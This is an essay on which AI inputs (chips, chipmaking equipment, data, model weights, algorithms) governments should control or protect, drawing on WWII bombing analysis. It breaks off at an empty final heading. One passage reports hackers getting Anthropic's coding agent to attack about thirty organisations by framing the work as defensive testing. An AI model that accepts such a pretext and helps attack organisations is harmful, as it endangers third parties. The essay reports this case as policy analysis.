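# Prioritising critical inputs in AI competition and security: chips, data and model weights

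## The inputs that make AI systems, and the ways states compete over them

To build a modern artificial intelligence (AI) system, developers need specialised chips and the machines that make them, electricity, data, training methods, and people who know how to combine these. Governments, especially those of the United States and China, now treat several of these inputs as matters of national security. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, China is trying to make its own, and the companies that train leading models must guard against attempts to steal them. No government or company can restrict or guard everything at once, because inspectors, security staff and the patience of allies are limited. Each must decide which inputs are critical, meaning that their loss would greatly reduce AI capability because they are important, hard to replace and vulnerable to being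 cut off or stolen.

### From the chip factory to the user

OpenAI's language model GPT-4, released in 2023, is old by the standards of 2026, but it is convenient to follow from beginning to end because outsiders have estimated most of what went into it.

OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 25,000 A100 chips, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Nvidia, the American company that dominates the AI chip market, designs the A100 but does not manufacture it. After a year or more of design work, Nvidia sends a chip's layout files to a factory, nearly always one belonging to TSMC in Taiwan. There, machines shine ultraviolet light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer and etch away what the pattern leaves exposed, repeating this layer by layer over hundreds of steps. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and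 only the Dutch company ASML builds the equipment for that. The processor is then packaged with high-bandwidth memory, which is built in stacks beside the processor and supplies data fast enough to keep it busy. This memory was perhaps the tightest constraint on chip production in late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

The chips need electricity to supply compute, the computing power for training and running AI systems. One AI chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven. By late 2025 the world's AI data centres had a combined power capacity of tens of gigawatts, which Epoch AI compares to peak demand in the state of New York. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) say that a Microsoft data centre in Iowa, of the type that trained GPT-4, probably has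 a capacity above 100 megawatts.

Training also requires data. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a study of how to protect trained models from theft, repeats a rumour that GPT-4 was trained on more than ten terabytes. *The Weakest Link*, a comparison of the United States and China by the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, separates training into three stages that need different kinds and amounts of data. Pretraining gives a model general knowledge and takes trillions of tokens (fragments of words, roughly four to every three words). Fine-tuning teaches it to follow instructions and takes millions of curated examples. Reinforcement learning on tasks, which produces advanced reasoning, takes millions of problems with solutions, or interactive environments to practise in. A country with plenty of web pages and surveillance footage may therefore still have few worked solutions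 for the third stage.

Algorithms determine what the chips do with the data. They include the architecture, the structure of the model before training begins, and the training procedure. The Transformer, a 2017 architecture on which later language models build, shows how much an idea can matter. Sastry and colleagues point out that its inventors had about as much data and compute as their predecessors. Such ideas accumulate. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that the compute a language model needs to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Developers publish less about their methods than they once did. Unpublished methods that let a developer train better models with the same compute are called algorithmic secrets.

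People supply both ideas and engineering. Americans for Responsible Innovation distinguishes research scientists, who look for new techniques, from research engineers, who build the software for experiments. Data-centre engineers keep thousands of chips working as one machine, and product engineers turn a model into something that people want to use. Product engineering is easy to underrate. OpenAI offered GPT-3 to programmers from 2020, but wide use came only when ChatGPT added a chat window in late 2022. ChatGPT drew 100 million users within two months.

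Training turns these inputs into a file of model weights, a very large set of numbers. The algorithm runs over the data, compares the model's predictions with the actual text, and adjusts the weights a little at a time. RAND estimates that training GPT-4 took thousands of processor-years of computation, at a reported cost of $78 million, and that its weights take up terabytes of storage.

Answering a question also takes compute, because the weights have to run on chips, usually in a data centre that the user reaches over a network. RAND put the cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price the reported training bill would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens, so someone who obtained the weights file could avoid the very large expense of training and pay only a small amount per answer. Serving millions of people still takes many chips, and IAPS's *Compute is a Strategic Resource*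 lists broad deployment, along with experiments and generating synthetic data, among the reasons no company working towards advanced AI has ever had enough compute.

### Compute, data and algorithms

The usual short list of inputs comes from Ben Buchanan, a scholar of cyber operations who later advised the Biden White House on AI. *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy* (2020), his paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a triad of computing power, algorithms and data: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." Buchanan's example was GPT-3, whose engineers gathered almost a trillion words and filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes of text, devised an algorithm with around 175 billion adjustable parameters, and ran it for days on high-performance computers. Eighty-eight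 percent of the people who read some of the resulting prose found it convincingly human.

In this scheme, compute includes chipmaking equipment, memory and electricity. Sastry and colleagues label talent a secondary input because people's work goes into all three components. The simplification is useful for asking which of the three deserves most attention. In an essay for *Foreign Affairs* in the same year, *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, Buchanan complained that policymakers focused on data and algorithms and neglected compute as a dull commodity. In a late 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he recalled being convinced by research on scaling laws, which describe how models improve as developers add compute. He brought that view to the administration that imposed broad controls on AI chips in October 2022.

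Weights are not part of the triad of compute, data and algorithms because they are its output. RAND bases much of its case for protecting weights on this point. Reproducing a model requires assembling all three inputs again, while someone who already has the weights needs only enough chips to run them and the architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that weights can also reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

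But weights are an input too. Every chatbot or coding assistant runs on a set of them, and the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that under the European Union's AI Act, a model counts as a component of the systems that companies build around it. A developer can also use a finished model to produce training data for the next one. Someone who steals the weights therefore gets both the result of a past investment and a means of making new products.

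### Four properties that shape the contest

Two equally important inputs can call for quite different policies. The choice of policy depends largely on whether an input is *rival* in the economist's sense, meaning that one person's use makes it unavailable to others, or whether anyone can copy it. It also depends on whether a country holds the input as a stock or needs a continuing flow, how many suppliers there are, and how much outsiders can see.

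| Input | Rival or copyable | Stock or flow | Suppliers | Visibility to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | Rival | Durable stock | One for EUV machines | High |
| AI chips | Rival | Ageing stock, fast-growing flow | Several designers, one main manufacturer | High in large clusters, lower in transit |
| High-bandwidth memory | Rival | Flow into new chips | Three main ones | Much as for chips |
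| Electricity | Rival; use consumes it | Flow | Many | High |
| Data | Copyable | Growing stock | Many | Low |
| Algorithms | Copyable | Stock that dates quickly | Moderate number | Low |
| Skilled people | Rival, though their knowledge spreads | Stock, plus new graduates | Moderate number | Medium |
| Model weights | Copyable | Stock, renewed with each model | Few at the frontier | Low |

A chip can be reused, but its throughput is finite, so a processor busy with one company's training run is unavailable to another company. Copying model weights costs almost nothing and leaves the original intact. A government can therefore withhold chips shipment by shipment, and failing to stop one shipment does not end its control over the rest, whereas a single leaked copy of a model may be enough to end control over that model. Algorithms are hard to contain for the same reason. Sastry and colleagues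 recall that the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Theft of a chip deprives the owner of it, while a developer whose weights are stolen still has them but loses its lead over the thief. Easy copying does help against sabotage, because the owner can keep a spare copy of the weights.

How fast a cut-off hurts depends on the flow of new chips relative to the existing stock. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, and Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity they add each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. If growth had continued at this rate for years and no chips were retired, total capacity would also double every nine months, and about 60 percent of it (1 − 2^(−12/9)) would be less than a year old. A country that received no more chips would keep those it had, but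 its share of the world total would halve in nine months. Its share would fall more slowly if growth slowed. Old chips also stay useful for longer than this calculation might suggest. Epoch AI estimates that, for leading designs since Nvidia's V100, the median time between a chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it is 3.9 years.

Algorithmic secrets lose value in a similar way. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, year-old methods need nearly three times as much compute as current ones (2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8). A stolen set of documents therefore becomes less useful over time, whereas a spy who stays inside the company can keep passing on newer methods.

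Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, describe a "dependency-strategic logic". It applies to an essential good with few substitutes whose supply an adversary could plausibly reduce, often because there are few producers. Their example is nitrates in the First World War. Germany needed them for explosives, Chile was the world's principal supplier, and the British naval blockade stopped the imports. AI chips fit the description closely, since only one company makes EUV machines and IAPS estimates that TSMC carries out 90 percent of leading-edge logic fabrication. The lack of substitutes matters as much as the number of suppliers, because a monopolist has little leverage over a buyer who can switch to something else. Concentration also helps whichever government has authority over the supplier. China processed 99 percent of the world's heavy rare earth elements as of 2023,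 and Americans for Responsible Innovation sees this as a possible chokepoint for American data centres, which need such materials in cooling equipment and computing hardware.

Visibility matters because governments cannot enforce rules on inputs they cannot find. Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on detectability, talent medium, and data, algorithms and trained models low. Large data centres can cover several football fields and are visible in satellite images, though the images do not show what the chips are computing. The high rating fits these clusters much better than it fits chips in transit. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China through the end of 2025, and the width of that range suggests that the shipments were not closely monitored. Weights are even harder to trace once they have left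 the owner's systems. The owner's security staff may notice a file of several terabytes leaving, but an algorithmic idea can be passed on in a short conversation.

### Denial, protection and acquisition

A government can compete over these inputs through denial, protection or acquisition. Denial means keeping an input from a rival, for example through export controls. Protection means keeping one's own inputs safe from theft, sabotage or cut-off. Acquisition means getting an input one lacks by building, buying, recruiting or stealing.

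Chips are the standard target of denial because they have all four properties: they are rival, the competing state needs a steady supply of new ones, few firms can make them, and large installations are hard to hide. Denial seems to have had some effect. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes Chinese laboratories, particularly start-ups, as short of compute. It attributes the shortage to both export controls and limited capital. The same policy would work poorly for weights, because there is no supplier in a third country to pressure, and a state cannot deny access to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

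The order changes when the aim is protection. Weights come first because a single successful theft cannot be undone and gives the thief the product of the whole investment, whereas a company can replace stolen chips. RAND also considers weights more practical to guard than the other components. Few tasks require anyone to read the complete file, while an engineer can memorise the architecture and much training data comes from public sources. This ranking assumes that the danger is theft. If a government worries instead that a war will interrupt production in Taiwan, chips move back towards the top of its list because of the same concentration of production that made them easy to deny.

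Kyle Chan told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026 that China is trying to localise nearly every major segment of the semiconductor supply chain in the face of the American-led controls. Recruiting people is a faster way to acquire an input than building a domestic supply chain. Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that Chinese state programmes pursue hundreds of top researchers a year with packages that include signing bonuses above $400,000. Talent is also hard to deny to rivals, because a free country cannot easily forbid its scientists to move or to think, and Sastry and colleagues argue that civil liberties rightly limit what governments may do about it.

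The three activities also interfere with each other. Controls on chips give a rival more reason to build its own. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) wants the United States to promote its compute abroad while preventing China from gaining access to it, but every chip exported under such a policy is another to track. Buchanan would have restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment to China earlier. But he told ChinaTalk that the best argument for a lead in compute is that it gives a country time, and that a country gets no credit for the lead if it wastes that time.

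## Stating the aim and testing each input against it

A government that withholds chips to gain time has to know why it needs the time and how much it needs. American policy has had several aims. Gina Raimondo, as commerce secretary, said that the chip controls kept a "clear focus on military applications". According to Domino Theory's *Semiconductor Sanctions*, the official explanation also included AI that improves military decisions, planning and logistics. Del Sozzo et al. (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, describe the purpose as constraining commercial systems as well as military ones. Miller (2025), in *US Chip Export Controls and China’s AI*, writes that Washington wanted to slow China's chip industry and keep its own lead in computing. He judges the results by China's chipmaking, the sophistication of its models and its share of the market for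 AI infrastructure. These measures can move in opposite directions. For example, a shortage of American chips may hold back Chinese models this year but also bring Chinese chipmakers more customers. Whether that counts as success depends on the aim and on when the results are measured.

In *The Beginnings of Air Targeting*, Rostow recalls that the American economists in wartime London who helped choose bombing targets wanted an explicit military aim, tied to the timing of the war, before they compared targets. They did not accept a general weakening of the enemy economy as an aim. "Slowing a rival's AI" is about as vague. It covers at least four narrower aims, and chips, data and weights rank differently under each.

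### Four aims

If the aim is to slow a rival's most advanced training, chips come first. A training run needs a very large and growing number of them working together. GPT-4 took about 25,000, and *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites expert estimates that a single leading model could need millions by 2030. Weights come second, because a rival that steals a model's weights still needs chips to train the next one. Data usually comes third, since a rival can collect or generate its own, although worked problems for teaching models to reason may be scarce.

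Such a policy can be expected to delay a rival by months or a few years. If two countries use equally good methods but one has a quarter of the other's compute, the one with less reaches the other's current level once the compute needed for it has halved twice, which takes about 16 months at the recent pace. The delay is shorter if that country adds chips in the meantime. The policy therefore suits a government that needs a lead during a particular period, but not one that wants to keep a rival from a capability permanently.

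The order can be reversed for particular military systems. A program that recognises ships from a drone, for example, must be small enough to run on an onboard computer, and its quality depends on pictures of the right ships from the right angles, so data ranks first. Secret weights matter less, because developers can start from public vision models, and data-centre chips matter least. Keeping photographs from a rival is also a different job from keeping chips from it, and falls mostly to a navy's own security staff. But the planning and logistics tools in the official explanation may well run on large language models, which do need advanced chips, so "military AI" is still too broad an aim for ranking inputs.

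If the aim is to limit large-scale deployment, chips again rank first. A big training run needs processors that exchange data very quickly, but a company can spread the questions of a million users over many separate machines. A large number of mediocre chips may be enough for this, so a rule that bans only the fastest ones leaves much of the capacity untouched. The total number of chips, memory and electricity matter more than the speed of each chip, and so does remote access to rented chips in another country. Weights rank low as long as strong open-weight models exist, because the rival can run those and lacks only the machines. The policy would also affect countries unevenly. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems. Most other governments depend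 on renting, and a supplier can cut off rented access faster than it can reduce the capacity of a country that owns its chips.

Weights become the first concern when the aim is to keep dangerous capabilities from small groups. A criminal gang cannot pay for a frontier training run, so it needs somebody else's finished model, and restrictions on training clusters do not affect it directly. In July 2026 British and American government institutes tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Woodward and Rogoyski report that on a simulated corporate network of 32 steps, which would take a human expert about twenty hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. The leading American models, whose weights are secret, averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole exercise once in ten attempts, and the strongest secret models did so six or seven times.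 Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the exercise. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would get less help from those models. The gap that matters for a small group may therefore be narrower than the scores suggest.

Chips still limit such a group a little. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and at one byte each they would fill the memory of 35 chips with 80 gigabytes apiece. That is far more memory than a home computer has, but well within what a cloud company rents out. Attackers also do not always need the weights. In 2025 hackers used Anthropic's coding agent to target about thirty organisations, after presenting the work to it as defensive testing. Anthropic attributed the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers were using a service, so the relevant barrier was Anthropic's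 monitoring of its customers.

Some writers apply the logic of chip controls to this kind of danger. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares chip controls with controls on dual-use chemical and biological inputs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares chips with uranium, since both are hard to produce and can potentially be regulated. The uranium comparison holds for someone who wants to train a model but not for someone who only wants to run one, because published weights are more like enriched uranium than ore, and anyone can copy them.

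### Compute limits in place of an aim

Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that the United States never settled on a definition of the harm it wanted to prevent, and that a measurable stand-in, the amount of compute, gradually became the objective. Research on scaling laws had given compute a reputation as the best single predictor of what a model could do. Compute also suited officials because they can set a threshold, license shipments against it and inspect data centres, whereas intent and use in the field are hard to measure. President Biden's executive order on AI cited chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber dangers as its reasons, but set its threshold at models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

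Gupta and Reddie think that an undefined aim is also easy to bargain away. In 2025, within four months of issuing a broad framework for chip exports, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind it, citing burdens on industry and damage to diplomacy. In December the Trump administration allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie argue that a working definition of "weaponisation" would have required officials to produce evidence for such reversals. That may be true, but a new administration with other priorities might have made the same decisions under any definition, and these episodes cannot show whether the lack of a definition or the change in priorities was responsible.

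Gupta and Reddie offer more direct evidence on weapons. The Ukrainian military makes large-scale use of models with millions of parameters, about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models. These models run on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer that they rate at roughly one-fourteenth of the power of an H200. A rule about frontier training clusters does not cover these systems. Gupta and Reddie also cite research in which a drug-discovery model generated thousands of potentially lethal compounds, again without frontier compute.

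Gupta and Reddie's other military example is Zhousidun ("Zeus's shield"), a Chinese dataset named after the colloquial Chinese term for the US Navy's Aegis combat system. Researchers at Berkeley came across it on a public website in August 2023. It contains 608 images of American destroyers and allied warships, with boxes drawn round radars and missile launchers. Gupta and Reddie write that its purpose was to train a model to identify and target these parts. They and their co-authors were more cautious in the original study, *Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024). They thought the upload probably came from ShanghaiTech University, but that the dataset's maker could have been a navy scientist, an academic testing ship detection, or an undergraduate hoping to impress employers.

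The 2024 team trained a freely available detection program on the images and scored it from 0 to 1 on a measure that rewards finding every part and penalises false alarms. It scored 0.926 on the dataset's own test images. On computer-generated views of a destroyer at sea, it scored 0.45 and found only about a quarter of the parts. It scored 0.34 on views from angles like a satellite's. Gupta and colleagues conclude that a military is unlikely to field such a model. Zhousidun is therefore weak evidence of a Chinese weapon. It is better evidence that suitable data was the scarce input, because the software was free and efficient enough for a small drone, but pictures scraped from the web did not prepare the program for what a sensor at sea would record.

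Defenders of the controls can accept all of this and reply that frontier training is a separate aim. CSIS describes export controls as a means to an end, and the end as advanced AI that needs exponentially growing compute, so a tank-spotting drone is not relevant to that aim. The aims also overlap, because Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* finds that the chips behind advanced language models contribute to China's military modernisation both directly and indirectly. CSIS's *Blocking China’s Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security* quotes a Chinese text to the effect of "No chip, no AI". Both uses do require chips, but a frontier laboratory needs a building full of large ones rather than the single small chip in a drone.

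Gupta and Reddie also report that Chinese firms trained two state-of-the-art models, Hunyuan-Large and DeepSeek-R1, on chips that complied with the export rules. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) notes that developers increasingly improve models through more efficient algorithms and better design, and depend less on raw computing power alone. Both findings are evidence against the belief that a chip rule can limit how capable Chinese models become, but weaker evidence against the claim that it slows their development, since efficient methods also help the side with more chips.

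Gupta and Reddie call compute thresholds an unstable substitute for defining and testing weaponisation, though they do not say compute is irrelevant. They would have an independent body test what particular combinations of data, algorithms and hardware can do in chemical, biological, cyber and military tasks. Officials would then use the results to set thresholds. This seems the better starting point for a government worried about specific weapons, but one worried about who will train the most capable model in 2028 still has to count chips.

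### Importance, externality and nationalization

With an aim in hand, a government can test the inputs. Ding and Dafoe offer a formula for deciding which goods and technologies need attention from the highest levels of the state:

strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is an asset's economic or military usefulness. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who make the decision. For instance, a firm that buys a cheap part from a single foreign supplier saves money, but the whole country bears the risk that the supply will be cut off. Firms and separate branches of the armed forces neglect such effects unless the government steps in. Nationalization here means the degree to which the effect falls on one country and not on its rivals, rather than public ownership.

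Because the factors multiply, the product is close to zero if any one of them is. Ding and Dafoe classify wheat as important but without the other two properties, since markets can handle any dependence its supply creates. Ozone is important, and its loss would be an externality, but the loss would hurt every country, so ozone gives no state an advantage. Integrated circuits pass all three tests. By the same reasoning, secret model weights give their owner an edge, while published weights of equal quality score low on nationalization because rivals can download them.

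Ding and Dafoe describe three "strategic logics" by which externalities arise. The cumulative logic applies where early leaders become hard to catch because costs are high and experience builds up. Their example is aircraft engines, where Chinese defence firms still trail the top producers despite state support. The infrastructure logic applies to technologies whose benefits spread far beyond the firm that builds them. Railways in the nineteenth century let workers move, factories grow and wholesalers send food over long distances, and no railway company could collect payment for all of that. The dependency logic explains Germany's trouble with nitrates, and also Japan's with oil. Japan relied on the United States for 80 percent of its oil, and the American embargo of 1941 had devastating effects on its forces.

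Chips fit the other two logics as well as dependency, because few firms can afford to make them and they improve many other industries. Ding and Dafoe consider the infrastructure logic the most central for AI as a whole, and think dependency gets too much attention.

The logics can also conflict, and the paper's example from AI is chipmaking equipment. American firms held around half the world market when the paper was written. Refusing to sell to China uses that position as leverage, but it may shift revenue to European and Japanese competitors, and firms in this industry need sales to fund the research that keeps them ahead.

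Ding and Dafoe stress that an asset's strategic level also depends on the strategy a state pursues, so the formula cannot replace a stated aim. The formula is also not enough to choose a policy. An asset that scores high may call for subsidies or better coordination at home, and denying it to rivals may be the wrong policy.

The historical evidence comes from American anxiety about Japan in the 1980s. In 1986 the US government treated the entire machine tool industry as strategic and negotiated five-year limits on imports from Japan and other countries. Much of that industry made mature, standard models, and no single country dominated their production. New suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain were starting to reduce American dependence on Japan for some tools, but the limits held back their expansion. Japan dominated narrower products, such as grinders for ceramics and other non-metallic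 materials.

In November 1988 Avtex, an American apparel company and the only producer of rayon fibres critical to missiles and rockets, announced that foreign competition was forcing it to close. The government could have certified other sources, and engineers could have adapted other fibres, but this would have taken longer than the existing supply would last. Officials and the aerospace industry eventually negotiated a deal that kept Avtex open. The US government had overlooked the fibres. The Pentagon's annual lists ranked critical technologies by their importance to the long-term superiority of American weapons, and a textile fibre did not stand out on that measure.

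In both cases officials worked at the wrong level of detail. A government that lists "AI chips" as critical may repeat the machine tool mistake if it restricts processors that many firms can make and pays less attention to high-bandwidth memory, which has three main suppliers. Finding the AI industry's equivalent of Avtex would require going through the parts lists. The cases illustrate the theory but don't prove it. Ding and Dafoe concede that Japan's later economic troubles weakened its machine tool industry and removed the long-term danger, regardless of US policy.

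### Eight tests for five inputs

The formula leaves out time. Avtex mattered because of how long the stock would last and how long a replacement would take. The economists in London coined the terms *cushion* and *depth* to describe the first of these. A cushion is the stocks, spare capacity, substitutes and civilian uses that absorb a shortage before it does harm. Depth is the time between the loss of an input and its effect on the capability one wants to weaken. Recovery time is how long the rival needs to restore the supply or learn to manage without it. If the rival recovers before its cushion runs out, the loss does not affect the capability.

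The table assumes a government that wants to slow a rival's most advanced training over about two years.

| Test | AI chips | Chipmaking equipment | Data | Model weights | Algorithmic secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | High; large runs need many at once | High but indirect, through chips | High for reasoning problems, lower for more web text | Moderate; a finished model helps to build the next | High; they raise what every chip achieves |
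| Concentration of supply | One main manufacturer | One maker of EUV machines | Many holders | Few frontier developers, plus open-weight publishers | Moderate number of laboratories |
| Substitutes | Weaker chips, rented chips, better methods | Older machines, for less advanced chips | Other sources, synthetic data | Open-weight models | Independent discovery, more compute |
| Cushion | Installed chips, stockpiles, chips now serving users | Machines already in factories | Everything already copied | Every copy already held | All methods already known |
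| Depth | Months | Years | Long; old data stays useful | Long; the rival can train its own | Months, as known methods date |
| Recovery time | Years by domestic production, less by smuggling or renting | Many years | Months, with labour and compute | One comparable training run | Until someone rediscovers the method or changes employer |
| Enforceability | Moderate | High for the largest machines | Low | High for a hosted model, near zero after publication | Low |
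| Cost to one's own side | Lost sales, retaliation | Lost sales to foreign competitors | Less open research | Lost users, distrust among allies | Slower exchange of ideas |

Chips and chipmaking equipment differ most in depth, meaning how far each is from AI laboratories in the supply chain. A laboratory that cannot buy new chips is affected when it plans its next cluster. It can postpone the effect by moving chips from answering customers' questions to training, and those chips are the civilian part of the cushion. A chipmaker that cannot buy new machines keeps producing with the ones it has. The shortage reaches AI laboratories only after the time it would have taken to equip a factory with the missing machines, produce chips there and install them in a data centre.

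Cutting off a rival's access to copyable inputs can affect only future datasets, models and ideas, because the rival keeps what it already has. This still has some value for algorithmic secrets, since methods become outdated quickly, but a rival can go on using a good set of training problems for years.

Chips earn only "moderate" for enforceability because their size and number help less than one might expect. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the controls depend on abilities they do not themselves provide. Officials must be able to check who uses a chip after the sale and for what purpose, detect diversion through third countries, and stop restricted buyers from renting equivalent compute or combining many weaker chips. Chatham House mentions allegations that Malaysia and Singapore have served as grey markets for China, and American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*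 adds that allies apply the rules inconsistently.

Hosted models are nearly the opposite case. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed licences to provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it disabled the models for everybody. This was very effective enforcement, but it also cut off American customers, along with businesses and government users in allied countries, who had no warning and no contractual remedy. An input that is easy to deny can still be a poor choice if the government cannot limit the denial to its intended targets.

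Chip controls may also harm other industries. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* describes how Beijing answered the American controls on advanced computing with its own controls on critical minerals, including licences for seven rare earth elements. Defence manufacturers need such materials. Another drawback is that controls push a rival to make its own chips, but Perry World House gives a reason to discount it: China knows that Washington could restrict chips at any time, so it will keep subsidising its chip industry even during a pause in the controls. If that is right, much of this harm to the United States has already happened, and relaxing the rules would not undo it.

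### Why the ratings should stay in words

Turning the ratings in such a table into scores and multiplying them, following the form of Ding and Dafoe's formula, can produce a ranking that depends on the numbers chosen for each rating. Suppose that input A rates high, low and high on three tests, and input B rates medium on all of them. If low, medium and high are worth 1, 2 and 3, A gets 9 and B gets 8. If they are worth 1, 3 and 5, which are also evenly spaced, A gets 25 and B gets 27, so B now ranks above A even though the ratings are the same.

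Errors multiply as well. Suppose each of eight scores is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the errors are independent, the product will typically be wrong by a factor of about three (1.5^√8). If they are all in the same direction, it will be wrong by a factor of more than 25 (1.5^8). Reporting the product to two decimal places would hide this uncertainty.

The tests also overlap. Substitutes have their own row but are also part of the cushion, so multiplication would count them twice. Cushion and recovery time have to be compared with each other. A stock that lasts six months is ample if replacement takes three months but inadequate if it takes sixty. Ding and Dafoe call the ones and zeros in their own table a simplification of continuous variables. The London analysts had actual figures for German production and losses, but Rostow recalls that they claimed only order-of-magnitude estimates,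 which were enough to compare targets.

Because the test results are multiplied, a zero on any one rules an input out, so a government can first strike out the inputs that clearly fail a test and then compare the rest where they differ. If the aim is to slow a rival's training over two years, data and algorithmic secrets drop out as things to deny the rival, because nobody can stop it from writing problems or having ideas, though a laboratory should still guard its own. Weights drop out because the rival can train without them and can download open ones. Chips and chipmaking equipment remain. Restricting chips takes effect within the two years. Restricting equipment takes effect mostly afterwards, though it also stops the rival from replacing the chips it can no longer buy. Over ten years, equipment could well come first. A government worried about small groups would strike out equipment,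 since such groups do not build chip factories.

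## What wartime bombing and Cold War export controls showed

Governments have ranked a rival's inputs before, when the American and British air forces chose what to bomb in Germany and when Western governments later chose what not to sell to the Soviet Union. The bombing left better evidence, because American investigators followed the advancing armies into Germany and compared the planners' estimates with the factories' records.

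### The economists' principles

The economists in London worked in a unit that Guglielmo (2008), in *The Contribution of Economists to Military Intelligence During World War II*, calls the Enemy Objectives Unit and Rostow calls the Economic Objectives Unit. It began work in September 1942 with scholars from the Office of Strategic Services, the American wartime intelligence agency. Its first task was to describe individual factories for the bomber force. The analysts visited British plants that used the same processes, asked the managers which sections mattered most, and cleaned a pile of German ball bearings to record their markings. Over eighteen months they wrote 285 reports on where to aim.

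Planners also had to decide which factories to attack. A British handbook of the time recommended the largest plants in a variety of industries, which produced a list of important but mostly unrelated buildings. The US air force instead asked the unit which industries, such as electric power, the whole German economy depended on. Neither approach satisfied the unit, and by January 1943 it had agreed on its own principles with Colonel Richard Hughes, the air force's target officer. Planners should start from an explicit military aim. They should weigh the damage against the attacker's own losses and effort, allowing for the ways a resourceful economy can shift the damage away from its armed forces. They should then choose the fewest targets that would achieve the aim and attack them persistently enough to keep them crippled.

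The Committee of Operations Analysts in Washington reached similar conclusions, as Arthur Ferguson describes in *The CBO Plan* (1949), a chapter of the official history of the US Army Air Forces. The committee's members were officers, lawyers, a banker, a historian and intelligence officials, and none specialised in industrial engineering. In March 1943 the committee recommended "a high degree of destruction in a few really essential industries" over slight damage to many. It thought that destroying about sixty targets and keeping them out of action might paralyse the German war effort.

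Urban areas took 69 percent of the bomb tonnage that the Royal Air Force (RAF) dropped on Germany, according to *The Age of the World Wars, 1914–1945*, a book chapter on the economics of the bombing. Sir Arthur Harris, who led the RAF's bombers from 1942, dismissed the search for key industries as "panacea-mongering". But the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945) found that the city raids before the autumn of 1944 did not substantially affect war production. In the ten bombed cities that investigators studied in detail, output usually recovered within a few weeks, partly because the factories stood on the outskirts.

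### How quickly a shortage reaches the front

The unit treated an army's stock of any weapon as a pool that production and repair fill and losses drain. The turnover time, which is the number in service divided by monthly losses, is how many months the stock would last without replacements. In April 1943 the unit used turnover time to tell General Arnold, the head of the US air forces, how long before an invasion he would have to start bombing production of a component such as ball bearings.

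| German weapon | Number in service | Monthly losses | Turnover time (months) | Monthly production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 2,000 | 650 | 3 | 650 |
| Bombers | 2,400 | 550 | 4 | 550 |
| Tanks | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Army trucks | 400,000 | 8,000 | 50 | 6,000 |
| Submarines | 300 | 6 | 50 | 22 |

All of these machines need bearings, but a shortage would affect them at very different speeds. If production stopped and monthly losses stayed the same, half the pool would be gone after half the turnover time, which is about a month and a half for fighters and five months for tanks. The unit estimated that halving the force would take five months for fighters and nine for tanks, because factories could first use up the bearings in stock and finish the weapons already under construction. These estimates imply a delay of about three and a half to four months.

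The same calculation for trucks gives about 29 months (25 + 4). If every German bearing factory had closed in April 1943, half the trucks would still have been running in September 1945, four months after Germany surrendered. The unit therefore expected no decisive effect on trucks or submarines within any useful period.

An attacker can also drain the pool faster. The unit thought the Allies should generally use bombing to cut production of weapons with a quick turnover, such as aircraft, and try to raise losses of durable ones, such as submarines. Events did not quite follow this rule. American bombers attacked the German aircraft industry heavily in 1943 and early 1944, yet the German air force accepted 39,807 new aircraft in 1944, compared with 15,596 in 1942. It still stopped being an effective opponent in the spring of 1944. New long-range American fighters were escorting the bombers,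 with orders to seek out German fighters, and claimed more than 1,100 of them a month from January to March. Such claims can be too high, but even if losses exceeded the unit's figure of 650 by only half as much as claimed, the turnover time would have been considerably shorter. Germany also lost experienced pilots, who could not be replaced by building more aircraft. The Survey never established what happened to many of the new aircraft, and some may have sat on the ground without fuel or crews.

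### Why the attack on ball bearings failed

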